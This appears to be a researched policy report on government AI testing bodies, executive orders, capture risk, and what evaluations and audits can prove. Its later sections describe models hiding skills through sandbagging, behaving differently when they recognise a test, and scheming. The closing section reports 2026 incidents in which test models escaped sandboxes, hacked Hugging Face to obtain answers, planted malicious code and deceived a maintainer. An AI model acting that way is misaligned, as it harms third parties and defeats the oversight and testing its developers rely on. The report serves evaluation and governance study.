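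The US counterpart, CAISI, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden, and by November 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year and has no power to compel companies.

CAISI has had a chaotic year. According to ABC News, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, would also run the centre for the time being. Raman was still doing both jobs in November. By August CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

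The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers, so there is little experience of using them. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle many parts of the Act unrelated to testing frontier models.

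### What $84 million would buy

IFP recommends at least $84 million a year and 184 staff for CAISI. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggested $50 million to $100 million. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to establish CAISI permanently in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). An authorisation permits later spending but does not provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year insufficient and proposed an amendment with $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost.

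A rough calculation shows the difference. IFP's figures come to about $457,000 per employee, including computing and other costs, so $10 million would pay for about 22 people. The policy analyst Neil Chilson notes that companies released six models in one recent three-month period. At that pace, if each review takes 30 days, two are under way at any time on average, with 11 people on each. If each takes 90 days, six are under way, with fewer than four people on each. A staff of 184 would allow 92 people per review in the first case and about 31 in the second.

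IFP considers autonomy more important than size. It wants CAISI to have direct access to a senior White House or cabinet official, place staff inside AI companies, organise outside evaluators and pay companies to do priority safety research. It also wants CAISI to be the government's central source of AI expertise, so that the health and financial agencies do not each have to build their own.

### Testing before release in the United States

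Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department signed agreements with frontier companies that let CAISI test their models before release. The White House then drafted an executive order to extend the arrangement. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the White House called off the signing on May 21, about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review would become compulsory licensing.

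President Trump signed a version on June 2 that BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes as scaled back. The text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces in full, gave agencies 60 days to design a process with these steps:

1. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
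2. The answer depends on a classified test of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, makes the decision.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Frazier and Rozenshtein put the window in the May draft at 90 days.
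4. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who can use the early access to strengthen critical systems.

The order states that this section does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The companies themselves have proposed going further. OpenAI's June 2026 plan would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could stop or reverse the release of a model that failed.

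### The next government inherits the tools

*Quotes* includes Karnofsky's objection to giving governments more options as a response to uncertainty about what to do. A company that preserves an option for itself can later choose not to use it, so the option rarely has negative value. But when an AI safety group gives a government an option, someone who may not share the group's goals decides how to use it. Karnofsky adds that most AI policies either centralise or disperse power, and that people have changed their minds about which is better.

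Whether this objection is decisive depends on which danger a person fears more. In the same collection, Rob Wiblin observes that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. Suppose a programme to build state capacity reduces that chance by a twentieth, but adds half a percentage point to the chance that a government uses AI to make itself permanent. For someone whose estimate of losing control is 50 percent, the programme removes 2.5 points of risk and adds 0.5. For someone whose estimate is 0.1 percent, it removes 0.005 points and adds 0.5, a hundred times as much. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the programme breaks even at an estimate of 10 percent, so with these invented numbers it is not robustly positive.

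Some kinds of technical capacity are much easier for a later government to misuse than others. A would-be autocrat would gain little from a team that can measure whether a model helps with bioweapons, but far more from engineers who can run, adapt and retrain a frontier model without its developer, because the state would no longer need the company's consent.

A dispute in 2026 showed why that consent can matter. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk (Zafar 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). Laws on supply-chain risk exist mainly to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging military systems through a supplier. The department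 used them against an American company over contract terms, which is the kind of reuse Karnofsky has in mind. This required no technical capacity, but if the department had been able to build an equivalent model itself, Anthropic's refusal would not have constrained it.

In the second case, the government directly restricted particular models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

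Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order, which came in a private letter, unprecedented. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, said the apparent cause was concern about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a national security review. Zafar reported a day later that Anthropic still had not learned why the government had imposed them.

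Ten days before the ban, the president had signed an order that said approval of new models would not be compulsory. That promise covered only one section of the order, and the Commerce Department acted under a different law. Companies that join a voluntary programme because of such a promise cannot rely on it to limit what the rest of the government does.

Still, neither case shows a government misusing its testers. The powers used came from procurement and export law, and in June the agencies still had seven weeks to finish designing the new testing process. So far, neglect has been a bigger problem for CAISI than abuse. The administration that inherited it in 2025 renamed it twice, left its budget small and let it go quiet.

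### An intelligence agency as the main tester

The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models need special handling. The agencies must consult several bodies about the overall process, including the Commerce Department through NIST, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST about a particular model. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, stresses how unusual it is for the NSA to have this role over commercial products. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it could on an ordinary federal standard. Foreign developers may also be unwilling to hand a model to an American spy agency.

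Critics fear that civilian aims will lose out. The classified test covers only cyberattacks, so a model that deceives its operators or helps an amateur grow a virus might not reach the threshold. An agency that breaks into foreign computers also has a conflict of interest, because a software flaw that a model finds may be more useful to the agency if it stays unfixed. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that choosing trusted partners could let officials influence which firms succeed, and that firms left out may be less prepared for new attacks.

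But someone with access to classified information has to do part of this work. Attackers would learn from a published test of hacking skill which model to use, and developers might learn how to train for a good score. IFP would have the Commerce Department lead on frontier AI as a whole and keep the NSA in a supporting role, helping companies with security and tracking attackers. That division would preserve most of the benefit of classified knowledge without letting an intelligence agency define what counts as dangerous. It would also require a functioning CAISI. CAISI, the civilian alternative to the NSA, has $10 million and no permanent director, which helps explain why the NSA has the leading role.

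### Testers who depend on the companies

Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, even without bribery. AI companies employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models, and they control access to the models. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan would have CAISI work out its methods together with the companies it measures. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is improving itself, so whoever helps define these terms will influence what counts as a failure. OpenAI's plan also calls for institutions that keep updating their standards, and Khan warns that such institutions are always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which will usually be a company.

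Some proposals for building capacity would deepen this dependence. Officials who work inside a company see more, but they also make friends there and may hope for a job. Marsh recommends borrowing experts from organisations that keep paying most of their salaries, because federal pay is too low to compete. This is a sensible way to hire quickly, but those organisations could have an interest in the results.

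Governments have partial remedies. Nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants and rotate them so that they don't grow too close to the operator. Khan suggests open consultation on changes to binding rules, and points out that with only about five frontier companies, a government could do the assessments itself instead of relying on a new industry of private assessors. Funding also helps, because an agency that can afford its own chips and specialists has less need to accept a company's account of its model.

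OpenAI has urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. On its own, this request could mean either that companies expect to control CAISI or that they would like one competent federal tester instead of many state rules.

The other possibility is political capture. ABC News, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November 2026 that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and funding. IFP had also asked for a direct line to the White House, but together with autonomy. Without protected independence, public reports or a permanent director, such a line makes it easier for the White House to suppress an unwelcome result without anyone else finding out.

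### Approval from a tester that cannot say no

A weak evaluator can do harm even if it is honest, because customers and legislators may relax once a company can say that the government has examined its model, whatever the examination found. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan a developer could release its model once the deadline passed, so the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. An agency with 11 people per model would miss deadlines or meet them by running shallow tests.

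Khan sees a larger danger in Congress cancelling state AI laws before federal testing is ready. OpenAI's plan would replace those laws with a federal system, and a bipartisan draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also combines a permanent CAISI with limits on many of them. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but the new testing methods may take years. California's law on frontier AI is already in force and carries penalties. If Congress removes it first, the promise of federal testing will have left the country with less oversight than before. Legislators could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests work.

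Government testing can lower risk even when the tester has no power to block a release. Thirty days of early access give defenders time to fix software, and a published warning can put off customers or prompt a legislature to act. Only early access still helps if the results stay secret, so CAISI's silence about its results is more damaging than its lack of legal power.

Giving the tester a veto, as Anthropic proposes, would deal with hollow approval, but a future president could use the veto against a company that had displeased him. Anthropic recognised this problem in its response to the June ban, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Requiring public reasons and a right of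 appeal would make a veto harder to abuse, but the supply-chain and export cases suggest that a determined administration can look for another statute.

### Governments act without expertise too

Most arguments that building technical capacity in government could backfire compare a capable state with one that leaves AI alone. Supporters reply that governments will not leave AI alone. Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* argues that governments will keep making decisions about AI whether or not the tools to analyse those decisions exist. Axios' *AI+ Government* made a similar point in June. The administration may not call its decisions regulation, but they affect the whole world because the leading models are American. At that month's G7 summit, other countries discussed how to avoid depending on US companies.

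In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without a settled process, the first serious scare would lead to a rushed overreaction. The ban on Fable 5, which came 17 days after their article, fits that prediction well. It was broad enough to lock out a company's own engineers, and the government reversed it in less than three weeks. IFP fears a larger overreaction of the same kind, in which frightened voters demand something as blunt as a ban on new data centres.

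Governments also struggle to acquire expertise during a scare. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), a policy analyst with nearly ten years in the field complains that people with little technical background and even less policy experience suddenly arrived after Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in April. This is one person's impression, but it supports hiring experts before the next scare.

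The argument shows that ignorance is dangerous, but not that more testers would have changed these decisions. One phone call delayed the executive order in May, and another apparently helped to trigger the ban in June. If the president and his officials make decisions this way, a technical agency several levels below them may never be consulted. It might even lend credibility to a decision made for other reasons. Extra staff reduce risk only if officials are required to consult them or if the staff can publish their findings.

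Marsh accepts that adding talent to the executive branch could be harmful overall, because it might lead to bad regulation or help a president take control of the industry. Marsh still calls this "a minor negative point", because the United States is fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret. The second reason is better, because state capacity is one of the few things that could expose such secrecy. It therefore makes it harder for company leaders to concentrate power, though it also makes it easier for a president to do so. The first reason is disputable, since a president could gain a great deal of power over a handful of companies without a coup.

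Marsh warns governments against hiring only people from the president's party or people who share the leadership's exact views on AI, and against placing experts under managers who do not understand the subject. An agency whose staff were chosen for loyalty would be less accurate and easier to misuse. Marsh would recruit from industry, universities and nonprofits, and put the best people in small teams with broad responsibilities.

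### Putting experts in the legislature

Marsh's preferred safeguard is to build expertise in Congress as well, through the proposed joint committee that could subpoena confidential information from AI companies. The committee would bring together the best-informed members of both chambers, perhaps for two years. It would handle classified material and employ its own specialists. Congress does not turn over all at once as the executive branch does, so no single election would transfer all of this expertise to someone with opposite aims.

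Placing experts in a legislature partly answers Karnofsky, because they can find things out and write laws but cannot order a model off the market or send anyone to seize a data centre. Winter and Bullock of LawAI want governments to build the ability to regulate well later, and that ability is safer in a divided body than in a single office. However, Marsh admits that Congress moves very slowly and that few members know the subject. Expertise in a legislature is also easy to cut. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science, and stopped funding it in 1995.

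Members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had stopped publishing reports, and the centre was still not publishing in November. Such a committee, with its own specialists, could subpoena the unpublished results and judge whether security justified keeping them secret, although a president might fight the subpoena in court until the results were no longer useful.

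## What AI evaluations can and cannot establish

CAISI's reports are only as informative as the tests behind them. When a model breaks into a computer during a test, testers know it has that ability. If it tries and fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have set the wrong task, used the model badly or let it notice that it was being tested. Companies still rely heavily on such negative results when they call a new model safe.

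### From a test to lower risk

Suppose a company wants to know whether criminals could use its new model to break into hospital computers. Testing lowers that risk in five steps, each of which depends on an assumption.

1. Testers choose a danger. They have to think of it before anyone exploits it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that humans miss.
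2. They build a task that stands in for the danger, such as exploiting a flaw in a copy of a hospital's software. Doing badly on the task has to mean that the model would also do badly against a real hospital, where an attacker may find easier ways in.
3. They draw out the model's best performance, which they call elicitation. They give it tools, clear instructions and several attempts, and they need to do this at least as well as the criminals would.
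4. They compare the result with a threshold. Someone has to set this beforehand and tie it to real harm, or the company can decide afterwards that any score is acceptable.
5. Someone acts on the result, perhaps by adding safeguards or delaying the release. That person needs the power to act and a reason to, and needs the result in time.

Companies test models at intervals, so a dangerous skill could appear between tests. They therefore look for precursors, which are easier skills that they expect a model to show before it becomes dangerous. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous skill is meant to provide a safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the gap may be so small that a model crosses it before the next test, or that a single improvement may bring both skills at once. A company that finds out late can still prevent customers from misusing the model by not releasing it.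 This does not address loss of control, because a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal use.

### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

When a model shows a dangerous skill or behaviour in a safety test, we learn that it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart argue that current tests cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do, because nobody can tell whether better tools, more training or cleverer instructions would have got more out of it.

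Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a hacking test in which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of the flaws of one common type. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts. Anyone relying on the initial result would have badly underestimated the model.

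How thoroughly testers must find a model's skills depends on the danger. To rule out misuse, they only have to get as much out of the model as criminals could. The company can give them an advantage by providing a version without safety training or letting them train the model on dangerous tasks, but they lose much of that advantage if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. Ruling out loss of control would require finding every skill that the model itself could use, including skills that no human has. Extra training can't bring those out, because nobody has examples to train on.

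Tests also cover only part of what people will do with a model. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classified 40 tests of how AI agents behave. In 34 of them the agent worked in a sandbox, closed off from real systems, and in 26 it had a restricted set of tools. Sandboxes guard against real damage during testing, but customers may give the same agent live accounts and many more tools.

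Models can often tell when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. So this awareness changes the behaviour that testers measure, and a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use. A misaligned model could also deliberately do badly on a test to hide a skill, which researchers call sandbagging.

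Testers can respond by making tests look more like ordinary work. They can use *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) to check whether they have succeeded. It measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how easy each test is to recognise.

### How far a pass should change your mind

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is dangerous. It has a test that catches 70 percent of dangerous models, and harmless models never fail it because they cannot do the task. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous. The test would catch 140 of those and miss 60, and all 800 harmless models would pass. That makes 860 passes, of which 60 are dangerous. In the notation of Bayes' rule,

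P(dangerous | pass) = (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.07.

A pass should therefore lower the company's estimate from 20 percent to 7 percent. This is a useful reduction, but few people would accept a 7 percent chance of a dangerous fault in a plane. A failure would raise the estimate to 100 percent if the test never produced false alarms, but real tests do. If one harmless model in ten failed, a failure would raise the estimate only to 64 percent, and a pass would lower it to about 8 percent.

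The larger worry is what the company does after a model passes. Testing can increase the risk of disaster if it creates false assurance, which is confidence in an AI system's safety that the evidence does not justify. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if the company keeps strict safeguards and a 50 percent chance if it drops them. Without the test, a company that keeps its safeguards runs a 2 percent risk of disaster (0.2 × 0.1). With the test, it withholds every model that fails.

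| Dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous | Risk of disaster if the company keeps its safeguards | Risk of disaster if it drops them after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 70% | 7.0% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 40% | 13.0% | 1.2% | 6% |

If a company would have kept its safeguards without a test, dropping them after a pass raises its risk unless the test catches more than 80 percent of dangerous models. But if it would have released the model untested and without safeguards, its risk would have been 10 percent, and every figure in the table is an improvement. People who disagree about false assurance are often disagreeing about how companies would behave without tests.

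Nobody knows what share of catastrophically dangerous models a test would catch. Testers could measure this only on models they already knew to be dangerous, and there are few of those. The share is probably lowest for the models that matter most, because a misaligned model that recognises tests is more likely to pass than one that doesn't.

### What companies' own evidence supports

The reports that companies published with their models in 2025 mostly did not support their safety claims. OpenAI concluded that its o3 model was close to being able to give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, but could not yet do so. On three of the four tests OpenAI reported, o3 matched or beat human experts, and on the fourth it did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing its limit. OpenAI did not explain why these scores meant that o3 was below the danger threshold, or what score would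 have put it above. Google DeepMind made a similar claim for Gemini 2.5 Pro and published the results of six multiple-choice tests with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons, but mostly did not say what the thresholds on individual tests meant or which tests had determined its conclusion.

Some results also suggested poor elicitation. A Claude model scored 0.21 on one set of AI research tasks in Anthropic's testing and 0.51 in METR's, though Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

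None of this shows that the models were dangerous. A company may have good evidence that it cannot publish, especially about biological weapons. High thresholds may also be reasonable, because test tasks are short and self-contained, and a model that does well on them may still be of little use in a project that takes months. But an outsider could not tell whether a company had good private reasons.

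Google DeepMind was more open in another 2025 document, a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It reasoned that this would require both the stealth of the most capable humans and basic situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using it. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither.

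For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months looking for flaws in the safety case. Google DeepMind had tested situational awareness with eleven tasks, but nine were variations on a single pattern, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. Suppose each task alone would catch 30 percent of dangerous models, and the estimated chance that a model is dangerous before testing is 20 percent. If the eleven tasks were independent, a model that passed them all would have a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous. If the nine similar tasks always gave the same result, the eleven tasks would amount to three independent tests, and the chance would be 7.9 percent.

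Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the skills that matter in real use. They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

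The reviewers judged the safety case by the standards of a release decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had written it as research. Google DeepMind had listed several of the weaknesses itself. The reviewers praised the company for publishing the case, since they could not have examined it otherwise.

### Safety scores that follow skill

Much of the public evidence about safety comes from benchmarks, standard tests for comparing many models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measured anything that ability tests did not. They combined each model's results on 12 ability tests into one score, then calculated how closely the ranking by that score matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. For 26 chat models, the correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench and 62.1 percent for Chatbot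 Arena, two tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences. The average correlation between two ability tests was 67.5 percent.

If a benchmark for "alignment" correlates highly with general ability, a company could raise its score by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting general gains in ability as progress on safety. The property being measured can still be valuable when the correlation is high, since more capable models do make fewer careless mistakes. A low correlation is also not enough to make a benchmark good.

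Later work complicates this result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that models with similar ability could score quite differently on safety benchmarks for AI agents, depending on which organisation had built them. The link between ability and misaligned behaviour also weakened once the study included more models. Greater ability can even make a model less safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design, which GPT-2 cannot do.

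*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, in a set of 56 benchmarks, those for the same kind of ability ranked models in much the same order, but those for the same safety concept did not. This may be because a safety concept has several parts, so it does not prove that the benchmarks are badly made. Still, a good result on one safety benchmark is weak evidence of a good result on another with the same label. Companies can choose the test that makes their model look best, so a buyer who reads that a model is "safe" needs to know which test the seller used.

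### Do tests crowd out laws?

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think evaluation does more harm than good. They mainly argue that test results matter only where the law makes companies act on them. Without such a law, they say, testing uses up money, talent and political attention that could have gone into passing one.

In the United States the premise is largely right, since the June executive order left testing before release voluntary. It is wrong about Europe, where the AI Office can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act calls for outside evaluations of the most serious risks. Companies can also voluntarily change how they release a model because of what they learn about its abilities. Anthropic did this when it gave selected organisations early access to Mythos because of how well the model could hack.

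Defenders of evaluation reply that legislators struggle to require tests that do not exist. They argue that making the work of competent testers compulsory takes less political will than creating an agency to invent the methods later, and that such an agency may produce bureaucracy with little effect. They add that evaluators helped pass the existing laws.

Even if testing is useful without a law, it might displace lawmaking, as campaigners charge. The charge is weak for staff, since an engineer who writes hacking tests would probably not otherwise be a successful lobbyist. It is stronger for donors, who can easily move their money, and strongest for politicians, who may cite voluntary testing as a reason not to legislate. Nobody has measured any of these effects. Good evidence for the charge would be legislators citing existing tests when they voted against a binding rule, while writing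 those tests into law would be good evidence against it.

The campaigners also object that evaluation reverses the burden of proof by making the public show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. Defenders answer that unregulated products start out this way, and that countries shift the burden by passing laws. American drug law developed for decades before it required manufacturers, in 1962, to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

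If the law put the burden of proof on AI companies now, they could not meet it with tests alone because of the limits that Barnett and Thiergart describe. A strict version of the rule would amount to a pause. The campaigners would welcome a pause and many evaluators would not, so this part of the dispute is about whether AI development should continue while the tests are inadequate.

### The politics of a frightening result

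Voluntary testing could also weaken a future law by getting people used to ignoring the results. In the scenario Leicht describes in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, a company publishes a worrying result, releases the model anyway, and no disaster follows. The next time evaluators raise an alarm, opponents of regulation can say the evaluators were wrong before. Using OpenAI's o1 model as an example, Leicht argues that evaluators should have publicly called for OpenAI to stop if the test results showed serious danger, and that the dramatic headlines were a mistake if the results showed only where the technology was heading.

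The same result can also support opposite conclusions. If a model schemes after testers tell it to pursue a goal at all costs, worried readers will take this as evidence that it can scheme, while sceptics will say it did what testers asked. Legislators will find it hard to agree on a legal threshold for scheming while such results can be read both ways.

Evaluators have little incentive to measure how often a model misbehaves, because a headline about misbehavior in 1 percent of trials attracts nearly as much attention as one about misbehavior in half of them. Companies can also benefit from frightening results, because a dangerous skill suggests a powerful product. Some donors fund both the evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluation, which opponents can easily criticize.

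Leicht wants every evaluation to lead to a recommendation, from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all. He also wants a clear statement of whether the concern is about this model or later ones. The evaluators don't have to make the recommendation. The proposal seems right, because people could later check who had raised a false alarm. It would also help with the fifth step in the chain, since a company that ignored an explicit "do not release" would have to explain itself.

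Leicht also wants to separate evaluators from the people who campaign for testing, and to make evaluators more strictly commercial. That would remove one conflict of interest but could create another if the evaluators' main customers became the companies they test.

### From testing models to auditing companies

A test of a model cannot show whether the company followed its own rules after getting the result. Barrett and colleagues note that regulators in aviation and nuclear power never rely on product tests alone but also examine how an organisation works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same for AI. Outside auditors would get confidential access to a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making, and publish conclusions that others could rely on.

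They give four ways in which a sound test of one model can mislead people about the company behind it.

- The company has other models. Auditors may examine the public product and never see an internal version with fewer restrictions.
- The product changes. A new tool or a looser filter can make it riskier a week after the test.
- Safe parts can form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still carry out a harmful plan when software breaks it into many small steps.
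- The danger may lie outside the product. Good safeguards on a public chatbot achieve nothing if a thief can copy the weights.

The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system and a few internal documents | Dangerous skills that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
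| AAL-2 | Months; staff interviews, decision records, samples of training logs | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

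Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. Their very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, so cost is not a serious objection to the lower levels. For the higher levels, feasibility is a bigger obstacle than cost. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

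Audits strengthen the last two steps of the chain, which no test of a model can check. An AAL-2 auditor can repeat a company's tests, check the results against the threshold and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. But an audit can also give false assurance on a larger scale if the public takes an AAL-1 report on one product as a verdict on the whole company. Auditors who depend on a company's fees also have a reason to be lenient. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, and at AAL-3 someone other than the company would have to pay them. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry out such audits, the sort of link Leicht warns about.

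The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September adopts part of this idea. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives everyone's reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

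Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to each hire an auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may be hired before there are any standards to check, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Sufficiently independent auditors could use the month between the deadlines to push for stricter standards.

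A company could probably keep its promise with a short AAL-1 audit of its best-behaved product, or it could invite an AAL-2 audit that also covers its internal models. Under the accord, the board committee must make sure the company fixes whatever the auditors find. If the auditors find something serious just before a launch, directors of the company that wants to launch will decide whether to delay.

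## Harms that evaluation work can cause

Evaluations can cause harm directly, in addition to any false assurance that a pass creates. A model may damage real systems while testers are finding out what it can do, and several such accidents happened in 2026. AI developers may also use the tests to make their models more capable. This is harder to observe, and most of the evidence for it is indirect.

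### Accidents in the summer and autumn of 2026

Tests of hacking ability are the riskiest for bystanders. Testers want to know what the model itself can do, so they usually switch off the filters that block cyberattacks in public products, then tell the model to break into a computer system.

In July, OpenAI was running such a test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. According to TechSpot, they also compromised accounts at four other online services. Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI contacted it. It had first tried to use an American company's model for defence, but that model's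 filters interfered, so it used an open-weight Chinese model instead. OpenAI tightened the controls on its research environment, accepting that this would slow its research, and gave Hugging Face a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defence.

Britain's AISI had an accident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to find hidden data on a simulated network. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human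 vigilance. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for three days.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that by the start of October, AISI had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring of tests and changed how it designs them, and could resume most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

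OpenAI's accident prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In the most serious incident, the models got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

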